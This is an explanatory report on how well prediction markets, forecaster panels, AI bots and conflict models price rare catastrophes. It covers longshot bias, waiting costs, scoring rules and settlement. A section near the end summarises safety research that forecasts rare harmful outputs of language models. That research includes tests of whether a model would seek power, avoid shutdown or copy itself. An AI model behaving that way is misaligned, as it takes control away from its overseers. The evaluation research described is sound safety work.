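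Contracts that open early can give warning only if informed people trade them. Kalshi's COVID contracts were available months before Omicron, but hardly anyone traded them.

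## Are prices of a few cents accurate?

Researchers can now use records of hundreds of millions of trades to check whether contracts priced at 3 cents pay out about 3% of the time.

Contracts priced at a few cents may pay out less often than their prices imply. Studies of horse racing going back to 1949 have found that bets on outsiders lose more money than bets on favorites. In this pattern, called the favorite-longshot bias, bets on unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced and bets on likely ones underpriced. If prediction markets have the same bias, a price of a few cents overstates the probability of the event.

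On Kalshi, prices of a few cents seem to be too high. *Makers and Takers*, by Whelan, Bürgi and Deng, studied 300,000 contracts and found that those below 10 cents won far less often than buyers needed to break even. *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, by jonbecker, used 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025 and found that 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time. A buyer at that price would lose about 16% on average, but someone using the price as a warning would overestimate the probability by less than one percentage point.

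### Three averages of the same purchases

The evidence is less clear in the largest study of the bias on Polymarket, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026). The study used 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. For each purchase below 10 cents, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what the buyer would have earned by holding the share until the contract resolved, then averaged the results in three ways.

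| What counts equally | Average return on purchases below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An "event" here is a heading under which Polymarket lists related contracts. A presidential election is one event, with a separate contract for each candidate.

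An invented example shows how grouping contracts by event can turn an average loss into an average gain. Suppose four events have one contract each, and buyers of cheap shares earn 20% on all four. A fifth event is an election with 16 candidates, and buyers lose 40% on every one. The average over the five events is a gain of 8%, but the average over the 20 contracts is a loss of 28%, because the election counts 16 times. If half of all the money went into the election, buyers would lose 10% of their money overall.

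Similarly, Polymarket events with many contracts tended to have worse returns, and giving each event equal weight accounts for almost all of the change from −6.3% to +4.1%. Buyers also spent more on events with worse returns, which is why the average return per dollar was so low. Returns didn't fall steadily as the number of contracts rose, since events with two to five contracts had the best returns.

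Which of the three averages to use depends on the purpose. A trader who wants to know how money bet on cheap contracts has fared would use the average over dollars. For someone who looks up a single contract as a warning, the average over contracts is more relevant, but it depends heavily on which contracts are included. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out contracts scheduled to close in the last 90 days of their data, it changed from a 6% loss to a 31% gain.

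### From losses to probabilities

The losses look much smaller when measured as errors in probability. Buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for each cheap share, and about 0.94% of the shares paid out. The error is only 0.23 percentage points, but that is a fifth of the price. When each contract counts equally, cheap shares paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 points. Buyers still lost money on average because overpricing took a larger share of their money at the lowest prices.

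Prices below 10 cents were more accurate, in percentage points, than prices in the middle of the range. Shares bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out almost 6 points less often than their prices implied. In the one-cent steps below 10 cents, the error never exceeded about half a point, and prices were too high in some steps and too low in others.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. In political contracts, the average dollar spent on cheap shares lost 46%, with a confidence interval from 24% to 68%. If that loss were the same at every low price, a political contract at 2 cents would have a true chance of about 1.1%. In sports, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no sign of the usual bias.

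These averages also combine cheap Yes shares with cheap No shares. A No share at 8 cents counts as a longshot, although it is a bet against an event that traders consider 92% likely. On Kalshi, jonbecker separated the two and found that Yes shares at 1 cent lost 41% on average, while No shares at 1 cent gained 23%. Events priced at 1 cent therefore happened about 0.6% of the time, and events priced at 99 cents failed to happen about 1.2% of the time. Traders seem to overpay for the chance that something will happen. In contracts on catastrophes, the cheap side is nearly always Yes, so these contracts may be more overpriced than the pooled averages suggest.

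Part of that 41% loss may come from the exchange's price scale. Kalshi contracts in this period traded between 1 and 99 cents, so prices could not go low enough to reflect a 0.1% chance. Even if all traders agreed that the chance of human extinction this year was 0.1%, a contract on it would have cost at least ten times its expected payout.

*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models a market where prices would equal the true probabilities if there were no fees. In this model, a fee on winnings generally pushes the price of an unlikely outcome below its true probability, yet buyers of longshots still lose the most after paying the fee. Losses after fees can therefore make a price look too high when it is too low. The Polymarket returns above leave fees out, so they avoid this problem.

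### Why the bias survives

On Polymarket, the errors were largest at mid-range prices. This doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that people overestimate small chances, because that should make the errors clearest at the lowest prices.

Another explanation is that some people knowingly accept a bad bet for a small chance of a big win, as they do with lottery tickets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for cheap shares made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases, so the taste is real. But these accounts lost 22% on those purchases, not much more than the 20% everyone else lost. Even the most experienced fifth of accounts lost about 22%.

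Heavy trading did not make cheap shares fairer either. The quarter of the data with the most previous trading had the largest loss, 29%, compared with 4% for the quarter with the least. This counts against the idea that a subsidy would make small probabilities more accurate by attracting more trades.

A third possibility is that betting against an overpriced longshot pays too little to be worthwhile. If a contract's price is 1.17 cents and the event's true chance is 0.94%, the seller has to put up 98.83 cents to earn 0.23 cents on average, a return of about 0.2%. The buyer loses the same 0.23 cents on average, which is about 20% of the purchase price.

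Polymarket offers a partial test of this idea. In some events only one outcome can win, and traders can use the same dollar to back bets against several outcomes. If tied-up money were the main reason cheap shares are overpriced, they should be less overpriced in these events. They weren't, but these events differ from others in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

Disagreement among traders could also produce the bias. Most people who think an event priced at 3 cents is impossible don't bet against it, so the price reflects the beliefs of whoever is most willing to buy. This explanation fits the finding that losses are spread across all kinds of buyers, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could not test it with the data they had.

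### The same price in politics, sports and weather

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures how far prices need correcting for each subject and for each length of time before a contract closes. It fits the equation

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where *p* is the price and *p*\* is how often contracts at that price win. With perfect calibration, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. When *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely events are overpriced. When *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme.

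The table applies the study's estimates of *b* on Kalshi to a price of 10 cents. It sets *a* to zero for simplicity, so the last column is only an illustration.

| Contract on Kalshi | *b* | Chance implied by a price of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, last hour | 0.69 | 18% |
| Sports, one to two days before closing | 1.08 | 8.5% |
| Sports, more than a month before closing | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Politics, two days to a month before closing | 1.83 | 1.8% |

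Events at the same price could be ten times as likely in one market as in another. Across all subjects, prices were closer to 50% the further a contract was from closing. Political prices were too close to 50% on Polymarket as well.

Applying these corrections to a 2-cent contract on a war would be risky. The study leaves out trades below 5 cents, where a one-cent move changes the odds by a large proportion. Its political contracts are mainly about elections and government policy, and *b* varied widely even among those.

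Weather contracts can be studied in more detail because new ones open every day. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 markets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities, with each market divided into several temperature ranges. The cheap ranges were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points two days before the day's temperature peak, but slightly underpriced three to nine hours before it. The error was larger for favorites, which were overpriced by about 10 percentage points six hours before the peak.

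They also tested how profitable it would have been to bet against the cheap ranges 30 to 48 hours ahead. In July 2026, 97.8% of 11,924 such bets would have won, but the bettor would still have lost 0.13% before fees, so the pricing error of under a point was too small to exploit.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that prices of sports contracts on Kalshi were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from the true frequencies just before expiry. The study also tested small probabilities using parlays. Because a parlay pays only if all its bets win, multiplying the prices of the separate bets gives an estimate of its fair price. For example, five independent events with a 50% chance each have about a 3% chance of all happening. Kalshi's parlays across different games cost more than this calculation implies, and the overpricing grew with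 the number of bets, even when the separate prices were accurate. A catastrophe that requires several things to go wrong has a similar structure, though its steps are seldom independent.

### The cost of waiting

The cost of tying up money can leave a low price far too high, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose an event has a true chance *p*, the deadline is *T* years away, and a bank deposit pays interest at a rate *r*. Someone who bets against the event at a Yes price of *x* pays 1 − *x* for a No share, which is worth 1 − *p* on average at the deadline. The same money in the bank would grow to (1 − *x*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. Betting against the event beats the deposit only if

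$$x \;>\; 1-\frac{1-p}{(1+r)^T}.$$

With a true chance of 1%, 4% interest and a two-year wait, the right-hand side is about 8.5 cents. If the price is anywhere below that, a patient, well-informed trader has no reason to push it down.

The waiting cost has much less effect in the other direction. A buyer of Yes would pay up to *p*/(1 + *r*)^*T*, or 0.92 cents in the same example, and perhaps slightly more, because Yes pays out as soon as the event happens. Prices between 0.92 and 8.5 cents are therefore all compatible with a true chance of 1%, and nearly all of them are too high. (A contract whose payout would lose its value in the disaster is a separate problem, and pushes the price down.)

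Interest on open positions narrows this range. Maresca reports that in February 2026 Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. If a deposit also pays 4%, a trader loses no interest by holding a Polymarket contract that earns that rate. The table shows how high the price of an event with a 1% probability could rise before betting against it beats the deposit, with no interest and, roughly, with Kalshi's rate.

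| Time to deadline | No interest on positions | 3.25% interest on positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 1.7 cents |
| 2 years | 8.5 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 5 years | 18.6 cents | 4.5 cents |

Without interest, a contract on an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 could trade at 61 cents when the true chance was 1%. Even a platform that matched the deposit rate would not attract every trader. A trader who expected 10% a year from shares, and ignored their risk, would not bet against the two-year contract until its price rose above 18 cents.

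These figures are upper limits, which prices reach only if some buyers overestimate the event's chance or enjoy the bet. Maresca simulated a market to see how far prices would drift. Ten AI traders, each with $10,000, received partial information about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and could put money in a deposit or in stocks instead of betting. The event was due to resolve in either four days or two years, and Maresca ran each version 100 times with interest on positions and 100 times without.

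Without interest, the average price error was 2.0 percentage points for the four-day contracts and 2.8 for the two-year ones. Paying interest cut the two-year error to 2.1 points, removing about 83% of the error added by the longer wait. Interest had an even larger effect on participation, raising the share of wealth that traders in the two-year market kept in contracts from 17% to 62%.

Waiting distorted prices by only 0.7 points in the simulation, far less than earlier work suggested. A theoretical model predicted an error of about 6 points for the two-year contracts. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied 1,787 real markets on the exchange Intrade and found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20 and 80 cents, more than 100 days before the deadline. The AI traders may have been more disciplined than people, and real long-term questions are also harder to judge. But even an error of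 0.7 points would be serious for an event with a 1% chance.

A reader can roughly estimate the waiting cost from the price of a contract that has the same deadline but covers something practically impossible. When the contract on the return of Jesus Christ traded at 4 cents, a 4-cent price on a disaster with the same deadline was little evidence that the disaster might happen.

### How many questions a test needs

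Suppose a market prices 100 independent events at 1 cent each, and none of them happens. This seems to support the price, but it has a 37% chance of occurring if the true rate is 1% and a 5% chance if the true rate is 3%:

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37,\qquad 0.97^{100}\approx 0.05.$$

As a rule of thumb, *n* independent questions without an event rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. So 100 such questions are only just enough to cast doubt on a rate of 3%, and they can't distinguish 1% from 0.1% or zero. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without an event. If the stated rate is 1% and the true rate is 2%, it takes around 900 questions to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

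Millions of trades don't solve this, because trades on the same event share one outcome. When *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* treats trades on the same event as related, its margins of error are about 50 times as wide as when it treats every trade as independent. Making the sample 2,500 times smaller would be expected to reduce precision by the same amount. For the same reason, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could not rule out that the average dollar spent on purchases below 10 cents made a profit, even with about 100 million such purchases.

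The shortage is worse for wars and pandemics. If none of the 45 storylines behind Fan and colleagues' deadline ladders had led to a particular kind of disaster, we could use the rule of thumb to exclude only rates above about 7%. A platform can have an excellent record on thousands of low-priced sports and cryptocurrency contracts even though its 2-cent prices on wars are almost untested.

### How scores treat small mistakes

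The choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster of rare events looks better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster says 3% while another says 0.1%. The table shows how much worse each would score, on average, than someone who said 1%.

| Forecast when the true chance is 1% | Added Brier score | Added log score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

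If the true probability is 1%, the Brier score favors the forecaster who said 0.1%, and the log score favors the one who said 3%. A forecast's error raises its expected Brier score by the square of the difference between the forecast and the true probability, and 0.1% is closer to 1% than 3% is. The log score depends much more on ratios, and 0.1% is too low by a factor of ten while 3% is too high by a factor of three.

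Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. The hypothetical $10 billion rule is worth adopting only if the chance of disaster is above 2%. If the true chance is 1%, the forecast of 3% would lead a government to adopt the rule wrongly, while the forecast of 0.1% would do no harm. If the rule cost $2.5 billion instead, it would be worth adopting at any chance above 0.5%, and the forecast of 0.1% would lead the government to reject it wrongly. For cheap precautions against enormous losses, the log score is usually the better guide.

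Luck can hide the difference under either score. There is a 37% chance that 100 such questions will pass without an event, and in that case the forecaster who always says 0.1% beats the one who correctly says 1% on both scores. An organization that picks forecasters based on a short record could therefore promote people who understate rare dangers.

### Forecasts that can be right early

Scored panels don't tie up forecasters' money, but impatience can still distort their answers. A forecast that war will start by 2030 may prove right next month, while a forecast of no war can't prove right until 2030. If organizers score the question as soon as war starts, forecasters who want recognition soon have a reason to overstate the chance of war.

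In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) prove that this happens under any proper scoring rule when forecasters value early rewards more than late ones. They then looked for the effect on Metaculus, which awards reputation points by log score soon after each question resolves. They compared 775 questions that could resolve only on a scheduled date with 798 about events that could happen at any time before the deadline.

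Events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on the scheduled questions, but only 17.1% of the time on questions about events that could happen at any time. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each of 202 active forecasters' answers across the two types of question and adjusted for topic. They estimate that an event with a true chance of 30% gets a forecast of 32.9% if its date is fixed and 36.4% if it can happen at any time.

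On a smaller set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, the forecasts were too low, which is what impatience would produce. This makes it less likely that the explanation is general pessimism, with people overestimating sudden events whatever the scoring.

The effect on a small probability is probably modest. In the study's basic model, a forecaster who values a score now 20% more than the same score at the deadline would raise a forecast of 2% to at most 2.4%. The waiting cost can add more than that to a long-dated market price. However, most of the Metaculus forecasts had horizons of less than a year, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with longer horizons.

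They consider four remedies and prefer scoring every answer on a fixed date, even if the event happens earlier. That is practical for a question about the next three months but not for one about 2050. Organizers could instead pay more for later successes or correct the forecasts afterward, but both require knowing how impatient each forecaster is. They could also offer no rewards, but that removes the reason to be careful.

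## How do markets compare with other methods on rare events?

A government that distrusts a market's 2-cent price could instead use forecasts from a panel, an AI system or a statistical model, all of which have published records. But records look better when the questions are easier, so a fair comparison needs both methods to forecast the same events at about the same time. Even then, the more accurate method overall may be poor at forecasting rare events if the test included few of them.

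### The US intelligence tournament

The best-known evidence about human forecasters comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015 and the Good Judgment Project won. According to Martin, the project had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, and its forecasts looked up to 549 days ahead. One question was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

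Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the project's superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than the intelligence community, even though the analysts could read classified information. Goldstein and colleagues (2015), the study Martin cites on this point, compared the two groups on the same questions. However, the analysts' forecasts were prices from the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, while the project's forecasts had been combined with a pooling formula. Some of the gap may therefore come from the formula rather than the people.

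Martin fed that formula's output into several statistical models, along with each forecaster's record and the number of days left, but none separated events from non-events better than the formula alone.

### Markets and panels on the same questions

During the tournament, the project also ran an experiment comparing markets with panels. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a "prediction poll". Both groups forecast the same 261 events over two seasons. Random assignment matters because people who choose to trade may differ from those who choose to fill in surveys.

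Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But polls of teams of up to 15 people working together were more accurate than the markets once the researchers weighted and extremized the answers. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when a warning is most useful.

A later study, *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2025), suggests that who forecasts matters more than whether they use a market or a poll. It compared markets and polls using either a large ordinary crowd or a small elite one. The elite crowds won, and the market and the team polls were statistically tied. The data cover 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years, according to Robin Hanson, who worked for a rival team, in his Overcoming Bias post *Elite-Only Financial Markets*. The study also found that a market using Hanson's automated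 market maker beat one using an ordinary order book, especially on questions that attracted little trading, as contracts on rare disasters often do.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) tested prediction markets and polls on the same people. Traders had to state their own probability before each trade. These stated probabilities, pooled by a formula, were at least as accurate as the market prices, and combining the two was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. So the prices did not fully reflect what the traders knew. One plausible reason is that small disagreements with the price aren't worth trading on.

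All these results are averages over many kinds of questions, and they provide little evidence about rare events. Even if 50 of the 261 events in the first experiment each had a 2% chance of happening, on average only one of those 50 would have happened. The traders also competed for rankings with play money, so the experiments can't settle how a large real-money market would have done.

### AI forecasters against people

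Metaculus ran the cleanest recent test of AI forecasters between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, answered 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compared the two groups' combined forecasts. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had clearly lost in the second quarter of 2025, when they scored −20.03.

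The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, their margins were often larger. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The questions ranged from Tesla's quarterly deliveries to nuclear risks, and Metaculus did not report separate results for the unlikely events.

In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about 50 questions, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won it on September 5, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Luck plays a large part in a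 contest this short, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The cup's questions also resolve within about four months, so it can't test forecasts for 2030 or 2050.

ForecastBench has far more questions, but its comparison with humans is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI were probably on par with human forecasters, with Cassi AI's system ranking highest.

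Thirty-nine superforecasters answered questions once, in July 2024, and Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the latest models answered none of the same questions. The Institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score does not change. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Institute planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

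Top scores on these tests also don't apply directly to AIRO, the weekly dashboard of AI forecasts, because most of them come from specialized systems, while AIRO uses general-purpose models. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

### Can AI improve on a price near zero?

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters see the current price or crowd forecast before they answer. An AI system could therefore get a decent score by copying that number. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what that score would be.

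| Forecaster, market questions only | ForecastBench score (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Institute's baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, from July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI, as of August 2026 | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters looked better than the price, and among that many forecasters, chance alone could produce two such results. However, other people had singled out these two before Dominus did the analysis, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved questions, compared with 0.100 for the market on the same questions (lower is better). Some of these "market" prices came from sites that don't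 use real money, such as Manifold and Metaculus.

Half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. Forecasters did best against the market price when it was near 50%, and less well when it was near 0 or 100%. This is the closest thing to a published result for the lowest probabilities, and it isn't encouraging.

No published test shows whether markets, people or AI systems are most accurate on events with a chance of 1% or 2%. Comparing them is difficult partly because small errors near zero barely change the Brier score. An AI forecaster that correctly gives 1% when the market price is 2% has an expected score only 0.0001 better than the market's, while the superforecasters' total advantage over the market was 0.017.

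Tournaments may reward habits that are harmful in a warning system. In a fall 2025 contest, 38% of the winning bot makers set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that winners who did this tended to score higher. This is probably because one very confident mistake, such as misreading old news, can wipe out a season of gains. But a bot with a minimum of 2% will forecast 2% for both a 1-in-50 danger and a 1-in-10,000 danger.

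The baseline models scored 51.5 without a market price to start from, which is another reason for caution because many catastrophes have no market price. But those models also had no access to news, and a system that can search would probably do better.

### Statistical models of war and mass killing

Someone has to think of a question before a market or panel can answer it, but conflict researchers avoid this problem by using models that cover every country. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo develop the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which Hegre and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper. Every month, ViEWS publishes forecasts for each of the next 36 months, both for whole countries and for grid squares about 55 kilometers wide. It combines many models, which use data on past violence, neighboring conflicts, political institutions, population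 and the economy. Researchers can check the forecasts against a database of deaths in armed conflict, including the forecasts for places where no deaths were recorded.

Past violence is the strongest predictor in models like these. A country at war this month will probably be at war next month, so a model can score well by predicting no change, but it would miss every new war. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". To see why, suppose a model flags 80% of the countries where violence is about to start and 10% of those where it isn't.

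| Countries | Chance of violence in a year | Share of the model's warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| With recent violence | 30% | 77% |
| Long at peace | 1% | 7% |

The model distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones equally well in both groups, but most of its warnings about peaceful countries are wrong because so few of those countries are about to have a conflict.

In a 2018 paper, Mueller and Rauh tried to predict violence from the news. They used a program to sort more than 700,000 newspaper articles into topics, or groups of words that tend to appear together. They then measured each topic's share of a country's coverage and compared it with that country's past. This comparison helps predict when the risk of violence will rise, whereas comparing countries with each other mainly identifies the ones that are always dangerous. Less coverage of a stabilizing subject can be as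 informative as more coverage of violence. A 2022 paper extended the method to more than 4 million articles and found the text most useful for countries without recent violence, where forecasters have little other evidence. The method still can't detect an attack plan that journalists don't know about.

The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks more than 160 countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing, in which an armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. A new mass killing begins in only one or two countries a year. When the project tested its model on years left out of the data used to build it, about two out of three countries that later had a new mass killing ranked in its top 30. Picking 30 countries at random would catch fewer than one in five.

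In a typical two-year period, perhaps two of the 30 countries on such a list will have a mass killing. The list is good enough for deciding where to send diplomats or monitors, but not for deciding when to evacuate.

No published study seems to have scored market prices and conflict models on the same questions. Fan and colleagues found that Polymarket prices were at 50 cents or more for 56% of geopolitical events a day ahead, but this covers only events that someone had already listed. ViEWS also covers countries with little or no conflict, and it forecasts over much longer periods. ForecastBench is close to a shared test because some of its questions ask AI systems and people to predict figures from a conflict database. Adding ViEWS forecasts and market contracts on the same figures would complete the comparison.

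### Bond markets before wars

Government bonds offer a much longer record of what investors expected. A war can make a government less likely to repay its debts, so investors who see one coming should demand a higher return on its bonds. Thomas Chadefaux's *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (2017) used bond yields from 1816 to 2007 to estimate how likely investors thought war was. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war, and yields rose sharply once fighting began. Their estimates did not become more accurate over the period.

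This is evidence against the idea that having money at stake is enough to make people foresee wars. But even if investors correctly put the chance of war at 20%, yields will still jump when it starts. Chadefaux also suggests that forecasts can be self-defeating, because governments may avoid the wars that everyone expects. The wars that do happen would then be the more surprising ones. A bond's price is also a much less precise measure of the chance of war than an event contract's, since it depends on inflation, taxes and many other things.

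### Forecasting the rarest outputs of an AI model

An AI company can run its model as many times as its budget allows to see how often it gives dangerous answers, whereas nobody can rerun a country to see how often it has a war. But the company's tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the public may send billions a day, so a dangerous answer that never appears in testing could appear after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this risk from a small test.

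They first measure how likely each prompt is to produce a bad output. A prompt that a model refuses once might still get a dangerous answer one time in 10,000, and that probability contains more information than the single refusal. The researchers then look at the most dangerous prompts in the test and extrapolate to the even more dangerous ones that a larger sample would include. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they assume that for large *n*

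$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}.$$

The constants *C* and *k* come from fitting a straight line to the ten most dangerous prompts, after taking logarithms of the probabilities twice. This method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

A made-up example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows of the table.

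| Only one prompt in … is more dangerous | Chance that it produces a bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5% |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter. Under the formula, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

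The total risk can be large even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be in samples of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.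 Underestimates are the more harmful mistake here because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, varying the standing instructions that a business might give the model. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice likely. A model's answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

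The main limitation is that the test prompts must resemble those the model will receive after release. Attackers try a new approach when one fails, and users find new purposes for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast after release with real prompts, which would help with gradual changes. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would be too expensive.

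A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), aims to measure rare outputs with less computation by breaking one tiny probability into several larger ones. The method keeps the cases that come closest to the bad output, generates more like them and repeats the process. If one case in ten survives each of four rounds, the estimate is 1 in 10,000, even though each round only involves a 1-in-10 event. The paper also proposes a proper score that, unlike earlier measures, still works when an estimate is exactly zero.

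*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes other methods that sample harmful outputs more often than they would naturally occur and then correct for the oversampling. Its own approach uses a quick test to choose which prompts to test further, without estimating the probability of a harmful output. That may be enough for a developer who wants to fix failures, but it gives a regulator no number to compare with a limit.

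All these methods estimate how often a model will produce a bad output, such as dangerous instructions. For a disaster to happen, someone would still have to follow those instructions and succeed.

### Results by method

The rows below describe different events over different periods, so they do not amount to a ranking.

| Method | Type of event | Horizon | Result on rare events | Main weakness |
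|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-money markets | Whatever traders want to bet on | Hours to about two years | 50 cents or more a day ahead for 56% of geopolitical events on Polymarket | Weak on timing; no price if nobody asks |
| Scored panels | Mostly political and economic events | Days to 18 months in ACE | Matched or beat markets overall; no separate result for rare events | Slow, with too few rare events to test |
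| AI forecasters | Almost any question | Mostly months in tests | About equal to top humans overall; little evidence near zero | Shared errors; may lean on market prices |
| ViEWS and news-text models | Armed conflict | Months to three years | Good where violence is recent, much weaker for new wars | Many false alarms in peaceful countries |
| Early Warning Project | New mass killings | One to two years | Two in three among the 30 countries ranked highest, in tests on past data | Most listed countries have no mass killing |
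| Government bonds | Wars | No fixed horizon | Investors tended to underestimate the risk | Prices reflect much besides war |
| Extrapolation from test prompts | Bad outputs from an AI model | Up to about 1,000 times the test size | Within a factor of ten in 72% of misuse forecasts | Assumes that future prompts resemble the test |

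## Can a contract on a catastrophe be settled and paid?

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner. If people survive, it pays nothing, and if they don't, nobody is left to collect. Even a trader certain that everyone would die next year would have no reason to buy it for 1 cent. Betting against extinction is much more attractive, because the bettor wins if anyone is alive to settle the contract. A reader's comment under *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* sums up the attitude of people who make such bets: "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

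Most catastrophes would leave survivors, but the exchange might go bankrupt, or the winners might have more urgent needs than dollars. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, and let *q* be the chance that, if it happens, the payout arrives and is worth having. The price then tends toward

$$\text{price}\approx pq.$$

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%, the contract is worth about 1 cent. Someone who read the price as a probability would think the disaster one-fifth as likely as the traders do.

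Readers can't correct for this because nobody knows *q*. A price of 1 cent fits a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves the exchange intact, or a 10% chance of one that wipes out nine payouts in ten. The price could even fall as the danger grows. If *p* rose from 5% to 10% while *q* dropped from 20% to 5%, the price would fall from 1 cent to half a cent. The cost of waiting pushes long-dated prices up, but the two errors would cancel only by luck.

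### When money is worth more after a disaster

In a disaster that people and banks survive, a dollar may be worth more than usual. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because they would need the money badly after a fire. A contract on a war or an epidemic can serve the same purpose. If a dollar would be worth *m* times as much to a trader after the disaster, the trader should be willing to pay up to

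$$\frac{pm}{1-p+pm}.$$

Under log utility, losing half of one's wealth makes each remaining dollar twice as valuable. A trader who would lose that much in an event with a 5% chance would pay about 9.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Fire insurers can charge less than their customers would pay, because few houses burn down at once. A large war or pandemic hurts nearly everyone at the same time, so fewer people can afford to sell protection against it.

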